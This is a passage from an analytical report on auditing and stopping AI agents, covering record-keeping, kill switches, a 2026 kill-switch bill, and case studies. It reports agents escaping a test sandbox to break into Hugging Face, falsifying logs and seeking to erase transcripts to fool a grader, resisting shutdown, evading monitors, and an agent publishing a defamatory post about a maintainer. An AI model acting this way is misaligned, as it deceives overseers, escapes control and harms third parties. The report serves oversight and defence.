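A claim about an agent is easier to disprove than to confirm. If a company says that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders, one delivered email with no recorded approval disproves the claim, as long as the record of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim requires a record that would have revealed any unapproved email. Zhao therefore wants companies to specify, before anyone starts checking, the policy, the period, the records and who writes each record.

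In Zhao's invented example, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without its usual software, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao classes the fourth email as undecidable, not as a violation. The company also lost an hour of approval records when it moved its storage, so nobody can tell whether a person had approved another email sent in that hour.

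A log can also record an action but omit important details. The IETF working group's September draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident records, but Zhao points out that the draft's minimum list of fields covers the action requested and not details such as an email's recipient. Alice's log could meet a similar minimum by recording "bought a ticket" without the date of the flight.

### Four places to keep a record

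An omission from a log can be detected only if the action left a trace somewhere else. The agent's own software can record the most. The host computer can record which programs ran and what they connected to. Sometimes there is also a *gateway*, a service that carries requests between the agent and the outside world and can record them all. The counterparty can record only the requests it receives.

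| Who keeps the record | Cooperative agent | Hijacked agent | Disobedient agent | Hostile operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | Useful and detailed | Survives if the agent can't edit it | Doubtful if the agent can influence the entries | Operator can falsify it |
| Host computer | Useful for programs and connections | Usually survives | Survives unless the agent takes over the host | Only a cloud company's record survives, and it shows little |
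| Gateway | Covers requests sent through it | Survives | Survives unless the agent avoids it or takes it over | Survives only if someone else runs it, and the operator may avoid it |
| Counterparty | Covers its own transactions | Survives | Survives unless the agent breaks into its systems | Survives, but may not show who was responsible |

When an agent has been hijacked, its own record is often the most useful, because an investigator can find the hidden text that hijacked it there. When the operator is hostile, the counterparty's record is the most dependable, but it may contain only a stolen password and a rented network address.

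Comparing two of these records can reveal missing or false entries. If Alice's bank lists four payments and the booking company's log lists three, the log has a gap or someone else used her account. If the log contains a payment that the bank never received, the payment failed or the entry is false. The two parties need a shared reference number for each transaction, because their clocks may differ and two tickets can cost the same. Some actions, such as deleting photos from the user's computer, have no counterparty, so the only second record may be the host's.

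Zhao's proofs assume that the second record is accurate and outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it. In the email example, other teams at the same company keep that record. This helps guard against a disobedient agent or a careless team, but a hostile company could alter all its records so that they match.

### When the Hugging Face break-in came to light

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested several of these records. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not intended this, and the agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, so they were closest to disobedient agents. Hugging Face could not easily distinguish them from agents with a hostile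 operator.

The main sources are a technical report by OpenAI, Hugging Face's accounts, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders responsible for incidents |
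| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI raised an alert | Staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | Another alert led staff to a compromised internal service | They took the service offline and saved its storage; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | It cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | It did not know which model was responsible |
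| 19 July | A third alert revealed agents acting inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies found the same items in their records | They connected the incidents |

OpenAI received the first alert two weeks before its agents breached Hugging Face, so a lack of records was not the main reason it failed to prevent the breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and it estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, but the people on call in June also received an alert and decided that the evaluation could continue.

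The two companies linked the break-in to the agents almost by accident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible.

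Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI computer in its own investigation. By 17 July each company probably had enough to recognise the other's half of the incident, but they did not compare records until the 20th. A routine way to exchange such details after an attack might have saved those three days.

### What investigators could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions the attackers took between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs that the agents had left on a separate computer service, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The total number of actions is unknown.

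METR had access to OpenAI's side and worked mainly with about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board that agents had improvised. About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR could follow how the plan developed, who assigned work to whom and when most agents turned to Hugging Face.

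In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, METR found that the agents had deliberately produced false records of what a command had done. The false records METR noticed were small tests and easy to spot. It could not rule out more sophisticated cases, and an automated search had missed some of the simple ones.

OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant that the agents had not altered those logs after they were written. A hash chain, like a blockchain, protects an entry from later changes even if the entry was false when it was written.

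Keeping the main record out of the agents' reach helped. Some agents edited or deleted logs inside their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they ran, apparently to fool the automated grader. They only rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. METR's transcripts came from outside the sandboxes, and METR did not see any agent succeed in changing past entries in them.

Some of the gaps had ordinary causes, such as sandbox resets, which erased the latest part of an agent's transcript. Agents tried to trigger resets to erase this record, apparently without success by 13 July, although METR noted that a successful attempt might have erased the evidence of itself. Many transcripts lacked a small part of the activity, and a small fraction of the agents' communication was missing. METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

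Attribution was strongest at the company level. The matching credentials, storage account and computer name leave little doubt that the agents were OpenAI's. The company's internal records identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in METR's investigation, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5 per cent.

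Individual agents were harder to identify. OpenAI had given many of them the same credentials for an internal service, so a login did not show which agent had logged in. On the message board, agents chose their own names. METR at first thought one of these names referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that it belonged to an agent.

OpenAI's records also contained some evidence of motive, unlike Hugging Face's. METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored so that they could trick the scorer, although such reasoning is an incomplete record of a model's motives. Hugging Face had records only of the agents' actions and suspected that an attacker was using either a downloaded model or a commercial one with its safeguards disabled.

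If OpenAI had been a hostile operator, investigators would probably not have had the transcripts or the message board, or been told which models were involved. Hugging Face could still have shown that someone broke in and much of what they did. The outside storage service and other companies whose systems the agents used might have provided further leads, but nobody would have been obliged to explain the attack from the operator's side.

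### The cost of reading logs

Storing logs costs little compared with reading them. Suppose a travel company handles a million bookings a day, each booking takes 20 rounds, and each round adds 4 kilobytes of text. Recording only the new text would take 80 gigabytes a day, or about 14.6 terabytes over six months. Storing those six months of logs would cost about $290 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Recording everything the model receives in each round would take about ten times as much space, because the scaffolding resends the earlier text every time.

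A person would need about an hour to read the log of one such booking, so the company has to check a sample or use a model to screen them all. If the model wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless bookings, staff would still receive about 1,000 false alarms a day.

METR's investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for analysing messages and running experiments. Many of the transcripts were extremely long, so METR had to delegate much of the reading to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents" running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. A future investigation would be more convincing if a model with no part in the incident did most of the reading, although GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement does not mean that it covered anything up.

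Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent its log of more than 17,000 events to commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then analysed the log with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Organisations that expect to investigate agents should probably have such a model ready.

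Outsiders also need permission to read an operator's logs. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the report noted. It also praised the company for supplying more data when asked. But METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions about the text. A regulator with a legal right to the logs would have less reason for that concern.

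### Privacy and how long to keep records

Deleting logs quickly protects users but can destroy the earliest evidence of an incident. OpenAI traced the agents' first file on the compromised service to 20 April, 91 days before it connected its agents to the break-in. If it had deleted such records after 30 days, it would have lost those from April and May. On 5 July, OpenAI had also saved the service's storage before rebuilding the system, though nobody yet knew how important that evidence would become.

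*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete private content without breaking the log's hash chain. Each entry's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content. The system encrypts the content and stores it alongside the entry. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the hashes and adds an entry recording the deletion. An auditor can still verify the chain and see, for example, that the agent made a payment, but can no longer read the reason for it.

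The remaining hashes can still confirm a guess about the erased content. An outsider who suspects that Alice paid a debt adviser £50 could hash that sentence and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the content before hashing it prevents this, as long as the system erases the number along with the content. The entry's time, the agent's name and the decision may remain visible, so the operator should restrict access to those as well.

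Selective disclosure works for logs too. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts every entry's content and lets the operator disclose one entry at a time. In a dispute over the June ticket, the booking company could give the airline the entry for that purchase and a Merkle proof, and keep Alice's other trips private. For second records, Zhao recommends that a gateway keep only the details needed to check a specific claim.

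Card customers can often dispute a payment for about four months. The booking company might therefore keep the full text of Alice's booking, including the page that misled the agent, for at least that long. After that, it could keep only the hashes and the outcome.

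## Kill switches and who can use them

A log can show why Alice got a ticket for June, but only after she has paid for it. To limit the damage, someone has to notice that the agent is misbehaving and stop it while it is still working. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares an AI kill switch with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become dangerous. A refinery is in one place and its owner knows which valve to close, whereas the booking agent depends on a running session, several credentials, an account with a model provider and computers in at least one data centre, which different companies control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a powerful system can't be shut down by pulling a single plug.

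### Five things to switch off

| What stops | Who holds the control | How fast it works | What else stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The operator | Within seconds, if the software obeys | The rest of that customer's task | Programs the agent has started elsewhere |
| One token | The issuer | Immediately if services ask the issuer at each use, otherwise at expiry | Anything else that uses the token | Whatever the agent can do with other credentials |
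| An operator's account | The model provider or another supplier | Once the supplier's servers learn of it | All of that operator's agents | Accounts under other names or with other suppliers |
| All use of a model | The company that runs it | Within a minute in the fastest published case | The work of every customer | Downloaded, licensed or stolen copies |
| Hardware | The data centre, the power company or perhaps the chip maker | Quickly if the owner is willing, slowly through a court | Every program on the machine | Copies on other machines |

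Ending a session is the most precise kill switch. If the booking company ends Alice's session, its other customers are unaffected, but she may be left with a flight and no hotel. That is why the EU's AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state". A token's issuer can stop the agent from spending by revoking the token. This works even if the agent's software ignores every command, because the payment service refuses the payment, but the agent could still use the airline login.

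Some products combine several of these stops. Axios describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the stop order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but this can be true only for credentials the product knows about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, says that agents under test have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

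On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Better identification would have allowed a narrower stop, but every user would have had to prove their nationality.

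### Stop commands and expiring authority

An active stop works only if someone sends a command, the command arrives, and the software that receives it executes it. A hostile operator's software will not execute the command, and an agent that has lost or cut its network connection may never receive it.

Expiring authority avoids this problem. The agent receives permission for a short time and has to renew it to continue, so the issuer can stop the agent by refusing to renew. This works only where someone checks the permission. An agent whose permission has expired can still delete files on a computer it already controls.

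How long an agent can continue after a decision to stop it depends on how services check tokens. Many services check the signature and expiry time themselves and do not ask the issuer, because that is faster. They therefore don't learn that the issuer has withdrawn a token, and keep accepting it until it expires. Suppose an agent takes five actions a second:

| Method of stopping | Longest delay | Actions in that time |
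|---|---|---|
| One-hour token that nobody can revoke | 3,600 seconds | 18,000 |
| One-minute token that nobody can revoke | 60 seconds | 300 |
| Central halt that takes 35 seconds | 35 seconds | 175 |

If the decision comes at a random point in a token's life, the average is half the maximum, or 9,000 actions for the one-hour token. A spending cap would limit how much of Alice's money the agent could lose in that hour, but it would not stop the agent from sending 18,000 emails.

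The time people take to decide whether to halt an agent can matter more than how quickly the halt takes effect. Under OpenAI's new procedure, Axios reports, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. At five actions a second, an agent could take another 9,000 actions in that time. Replacing a token that expires after one minute with a halt that takes 35 seconds prevents at most 125 actions, while deciding ten minutes sooner prevents 3,000.

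Short tokens also make agents depend more on the issuer's servers. A company with 10,000 agents running at once would have to issue about 167 one-minute tokens a second, compared with about 3 one-hour tokens. If the issuing server failed for five minutes, every agent with one-minute tokens would stop, but only about 1 in 12 of those with one-hour tokens would. An attacker could cause the same stoppage by overloading the server. A sensible compromise is to use one-minute tokens for payments and longer ones for fare searches.

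### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central halt system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the process. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training and, if it finds a problem, can alert staff or pause the job itself, depending on the risk. It sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not.

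The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a store of recent answers that saves the servers from checking with Control Room every time. A job can continue until its cached permission expires. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually wants jobs to stop immediately.

In practice this is closer to expiring authority than to a stop command, because the job does not have to receive or obey anything. The system also *fails closed*, meaning that it refuses requests it cannot check. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all jobs that depend on it until it works again. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI also trains its models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online.

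Control Room covers research, including training, testing and data processing. 凤凰网 reported that the system already applied to all research on frontier models, OpenAI's most advanced, and that the company was extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services use a separate, more centralised system with its own emergency procedures, so the booking company cannot infer from the 35-second figure how quickly OpenAI could stop a customer's agent.

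Control Room also stops only a model's output. If an agent has started an ordinary program on someone else's computer, that program can keep copying files after the model stops. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used several outside services, so cutting off their model might not have stopped everything they had started. Responders also have to find such programs and revoke the credentials they use.

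### Whether an agent can reach the switch

A kill switch is useful only if the agent cannot disable it. This is not a concern with a cooperative agent, and it is rarely one with a hijacked agent. Hidden text on a web page can change what the model outputs, but it does not give the attacker access to the systems that control the agent. The exception is an agent with administrator access, because an attacker could tell it to turn off its own monitoring.

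A kill switch is much harder to rely on when the agent resists it. Semafor noted in July 2026 that some models have resisted shutdown in tests, including by trying to disable the switch. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could also falsify the monitoring data, deceive or pressure the people who would order a shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry out the order. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out.

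After GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range, part of that scenario no longer requires much imagination.

Monitoring can also miss an attack, in which case a faster halt makes no difference. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

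A system that fails closed protects better against an agent that crashes the controls than against one that quietly takes them over. If an agent obtained an administrator's login to Control Room, it might be able to mark its own job as permitted, and the servers would refuse the job only if something detected the tampering. Operators can reduce this risk by giving a second kill switch to another company, such as a bank that can cancel the agent's payment token. The agent would then have to break into the bank as well, because the operator's passwords would not work there.

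A hostile operator has no intention of using its own switch, which leaves only the stops that others hold.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make some kill switches compulsory. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system or builds it into another one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions every year.

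Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Lieu's office also lists throttling (slowing a system down) as a required ability, but the text says only that the Secretary must *consider* requiring it, along with other graduated measures such as disabling one capability and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would have 90 days to issue the binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might learn the requirements long before they get advice on meeting them.

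The government could order a company to act once the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count, outside testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended conduct by the system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
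- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last item is broad. Read literally, it applies when hidden text on a hotel's page makes a booking agent send £150 to a thief, since neither the developer nor the operator intended that. But the bill requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. For the hotel payment, that might mean suspending one account.

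After an order, the company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. Preserving the weights would let investigators study the model later, but the model would still exist after a shutdown, and the company would have to protect the saved copy from theft.

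The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. Even the smaller fine exceeds the $1.37 million a day that a company at the $500 million threshold earns from its system. But a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a software bug could therefore escape a fine by fixing the bug afterwards. Companies would have a better reason to test their switches if the exception covered defects found in a drill but not those found in an emergency.

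The reporting deadline is also generous. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the Secretary, and an agent taking five actions a second could take 6.48 million in that time. The company could stop the agent on its own initiative during those 15 days, but the government could not order it to unless it heard of the incident some other way.

### The case for the bill and the objections

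The bill's sponsors argue that no law now requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic's models. The sponsors believe the government needs clear authority and a set procedure before the next emergency. Supporters add that customers will trust AI systems with more important work if someone can reliably stop them.

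The bill fits both incidents poorly. The Commerce Department acted in June because of the models' hacking abilities, according to Lieu's office, but an ability alone is not a covered incident. The system must do something on the bill's list. The July break-in began during a test, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, objects that this exclusion leaves out the events that prompted the bill. The government could reply that agents attacking another company's live systems have left the test, but the text does not make that clear. Congress could fix this by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

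*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, criticises kill-switch proposals for leaving unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill is much less clear about what to shut off, because an order could cover anything from one account to an entire model. It is weakest on when a shutdown is justified. A single concealed action would meet the threshold for an order, and the bill's only guidance on severity is the word "proportionate".

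The CyberScoop article mainly criticizes a compulsory switch as a deliberate weakness. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since the Clipper Chip exposed private messages, whereas a kill switch takes a service offline.

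The word "backdoor" is misleading for models that run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic could already shut its models down in June without any such law. The objection is stronger if the bill leads companies to build faster and more centralized controls, because one stolen login could then stop the work of banks, hospitals and power companies that rely on the same model. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would reduce that risk but add delay. Suspending one account is less dangerous and could remain a one-person decision.

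Customers would also need a plan for losing a model without warning. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) recommends one because a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world. Foreign customers have the most to worry about because another country's government would make the decision. In September, the British government rejected calls to build its own switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). A British order could stop the use of a model in Britain but could not shut down the American servers it runs on.

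### What a drill can test

A law that requires a kill switch does not ensure that the switch works. H.R. 9917 requires a "technical capability" and an audit after an emergency order. Its text does not require drills, but the Secretary's rules could add them.

| Capability | Possible drill | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Run a test agent, suspend its account and count the actions that still succeed | Whether the same person has other accounts |
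| Stop a model's output | Stop one model in one region for a few minutes | Whether a worldwide stop works under heavy use |
| Fail closed | Turn off the control system and see whether servers refuse requests | Whether they refuse after a quiet takeover |
| Move to a backup | Switch some customers to an earlier version | Whether the backup can serve everyone at once |
| Preserve records | Check that logs and weights survive a shutdown | Whether the logs were complete and true |
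| Stop a disobedient agent | Instruct a test agent to resist | Whether a real one would try something else |

An outside inspector should choose when to run a kill-switch drill and measure the result at the service the agent is using. A booking company could report that it stopped an agent in 20 seconds while a payment service kept accepting the agent's token for another 40 seconds. The inspector would learn this only from the payment service's records.

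A kill switch can pass many drills and still be unreliable. A switch that fails one time in ten would pass 20 drills in a row about 12 per cent of the time. Drills are also better at finding random faults, such as an overloaded server or an outdated list of staff to call, than weaknesses that an agent deliberately looks for. No drill can show that investigators know about every copy of an agent or every credential it has.

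### Copies and published weights

A developer stops a model by refusing requests to its servers. This can stop an agent even after it has spread, as long as the agent still needs those servers. Suppose the booking agent's scaffolding and memory are copied to 1,000 rented computers, but every copy still uses the same model hosted by the developer. The developer can stop all the copies without finding the computers, if it can tell which requests come from the copies. If the copies use 1,000 stolen accounts, the developer may have to choose between missing some of them and cutting off honest customers too.

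An agent that runs its own copy of a model needs nothing from the developer. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes, which can be downloaded in under nine minutes over a fast home connection of one gigabit a second. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and the developer loses control of the model. The developer could build a kill switch into the software it distributes with the weights, but a hostile operator can run the same weights with other software.

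H.R. 9917 would have little effect on models whose weights are published. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar mechanism, so a developer that only publishes files might not be covered. The Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, but covering such a developer would not recall copies people had already made.

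Private licences can cause the same problem even if the model is never published. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized company that licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and feeds the company false logs. The developer's own switch cannot stop it, because the licence lets the developer limit what the company may build but gives it no control over the running agent.

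### Licences built into chips

Some proposals put the kill switch in the processor, since every copy of a model needs one to run. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed an "operating license" for AI chips, under which a chip would work only with a valid authorisation. In a similar proposal from the same year, quoted on Slashdot, a regulator would periodically renew the licence, and chips would stop or slow down if their licence expired.

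A chip licence that must be renewed is another form of expiring authority, applied to hardware instead of a token. Even if a hostile operator cut the machine off from the internet, the chip would stop without a command when its licence expired. But an agent taking five actions a second could take almost 13 million before a 30-day licence ran out. A one-hour licence would stop it much sooner, but would be much more dangerous if the renewal service failed, since every licensed chip could stop within the hour. The paper excerpted on Slashdot warns that criminals might attack such a switch.

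The licence would also stop everything else on the chip, including other customers' work. To stop one agent, the regulator would need to know which chips it was using, and if the agent moved every day, the regulator would keep stopping machines the agent had already left. Licences are better suited to large, stable installations, such as the computers that train a new model, than to an agent that can run on a few chips anywhere.

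The mechanism would have to resist an owner who can open the machine, which current attestation hardware cannot do. Versions of the licensing technology exist, but the think tank acknowledges that they need more protection against sophisticated attacks. It also suggests that countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism. Even then, chips sold earlier without it would keep working for years.

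### An agent already spread across networks

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut the electricity quickly. They treat this as the last of six steps, after monitoring, withdrawing credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre and forcing network companies to disconnect it. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time.

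Even a quick decision to shut down an agent might not work. Cutting grid power might not stop it, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Disconnecting the network would mean contacting many private companies, and one missed connection could be enough to keep the agent online. Investigators would also have to find the building where the agent was running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a rogue agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

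Colgan and colleagues therefore think cutting power is useful mainly against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They consider cutting power unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

To shut down an agent that copies itself, responders must stop copies faster than the agent replaces them. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and responders find and stop 90 per cent of them every hour. If each of the remaining 100 starts four new copies in that hour, the total falls to 500, and at the same rates almost none would be left after ten hours. If each starts nine, the total stays at 1,000. If each starts 14, the total rises to 1,500.

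Responders can improve these odds by slowing the copying as well as stopping existing copies. If all the copies rent computers with the same stolen card, the bank can block the card without anyone having to locate the machines. Copies that are already running may continue until their rentals end, but they will need another way to pay for more computers.

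## Agents whose operators do not cooperate

Blocking a stolen card can slow an agent down, but it doesn't reveal who started the agent. An operator who registers nothing and publishes no log can stay unknown even after the agent publicly harms someone. This happened in February 2026, when an agent harmed Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts.

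### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An agent called MJ Rathbun used its account on the code-sharing site GitHub to propose a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the change. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". In his first description of the incident, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent had studied his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the attack to 11 February and describes the operator and the model as unidentified.

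It was fairly easy to tell that the account belonged to an agent. Willison (2026) noticed a row of crustacean emoji on its profile, a habit among users of the agent software OpenClaw, and its website openly described it as an agent. This did not help Shambaugh find the owner. He told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he would have had to subpoena GitHub for an email address and then Google for the account information behind that address.

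Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to the operator's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent was set up as a "social experiment". It ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement also contains the line "I did tell it what to say", which is probably a slip for "did not", but no outsider has a log to check the operator's account against.

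Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an agent. His main evidence was that the account had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published long, researched posts faster than a person could write them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents in which AI systems schemed, also leans towards misalignment rather than malicious prompting as the explanation. These odds seem reasonable, but the 59 hours of activity show only that nobody steered the agent the whole time, and the operator could have typed an order to attack in under a minute.

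It is unclear whether the agent disobeyed. The file that defined its personality contained both "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". Either the operator or the agent may have written the first line, since OpenClaw lets agents edit that file. Outsiders could not tell whether the operator was hostile or was careless and had a badly behaved agent.

### What OpenClaw changed

OpenClaw is free scaffolding that people can run on their own computers or on rented ones. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes it as a set of prompts, a connector to services such as email and Slack, and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* reports that a university group started its agents on rented machines with a single command. Matplotlib's maintainers had mostly dealt with people who pasted in a chatbot's output, but within weeks of OpenClaw's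 release they began to see fully autonomous accounts. A rule addressed to companies that sell agents does not cover these operators, because they assemble the agents themselves.

Nobody knows how many such agents exist. Security companies count *exposed* OpenClaw instances, whose control panel anyone on the internet can reach. By default, the panel can be reached only from the computer it runs on, so exposure is often a mistake. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that SecurityScorecard had found 40,214, a count that later reached 135,000. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) found 63,070 in Censys data for 31 March.

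CyberDesserts concluded that exposure had fallen by 53 per cent since February, but this compares one company's count with another's. Censys' own figures almost tripled between January and March, though the two searches used different criteria. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a much higher figure, more than 500,000, for late March. The count of 63,070 is better documented, since it comes with the exact search and covers only machines that had responded within the previous day or so. It is still not a count of users, because it leaves out agents on properly configured home computers and may include idle instances.

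### Where the agent still needs someone else

An operator who ignores every rule on agents may still need a computer, a model, a way to pay and an account on the service where the agent acts, so the rules could be enforced through any of these suppliers.

| Checkpoint | What it can verify | What the law requires | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
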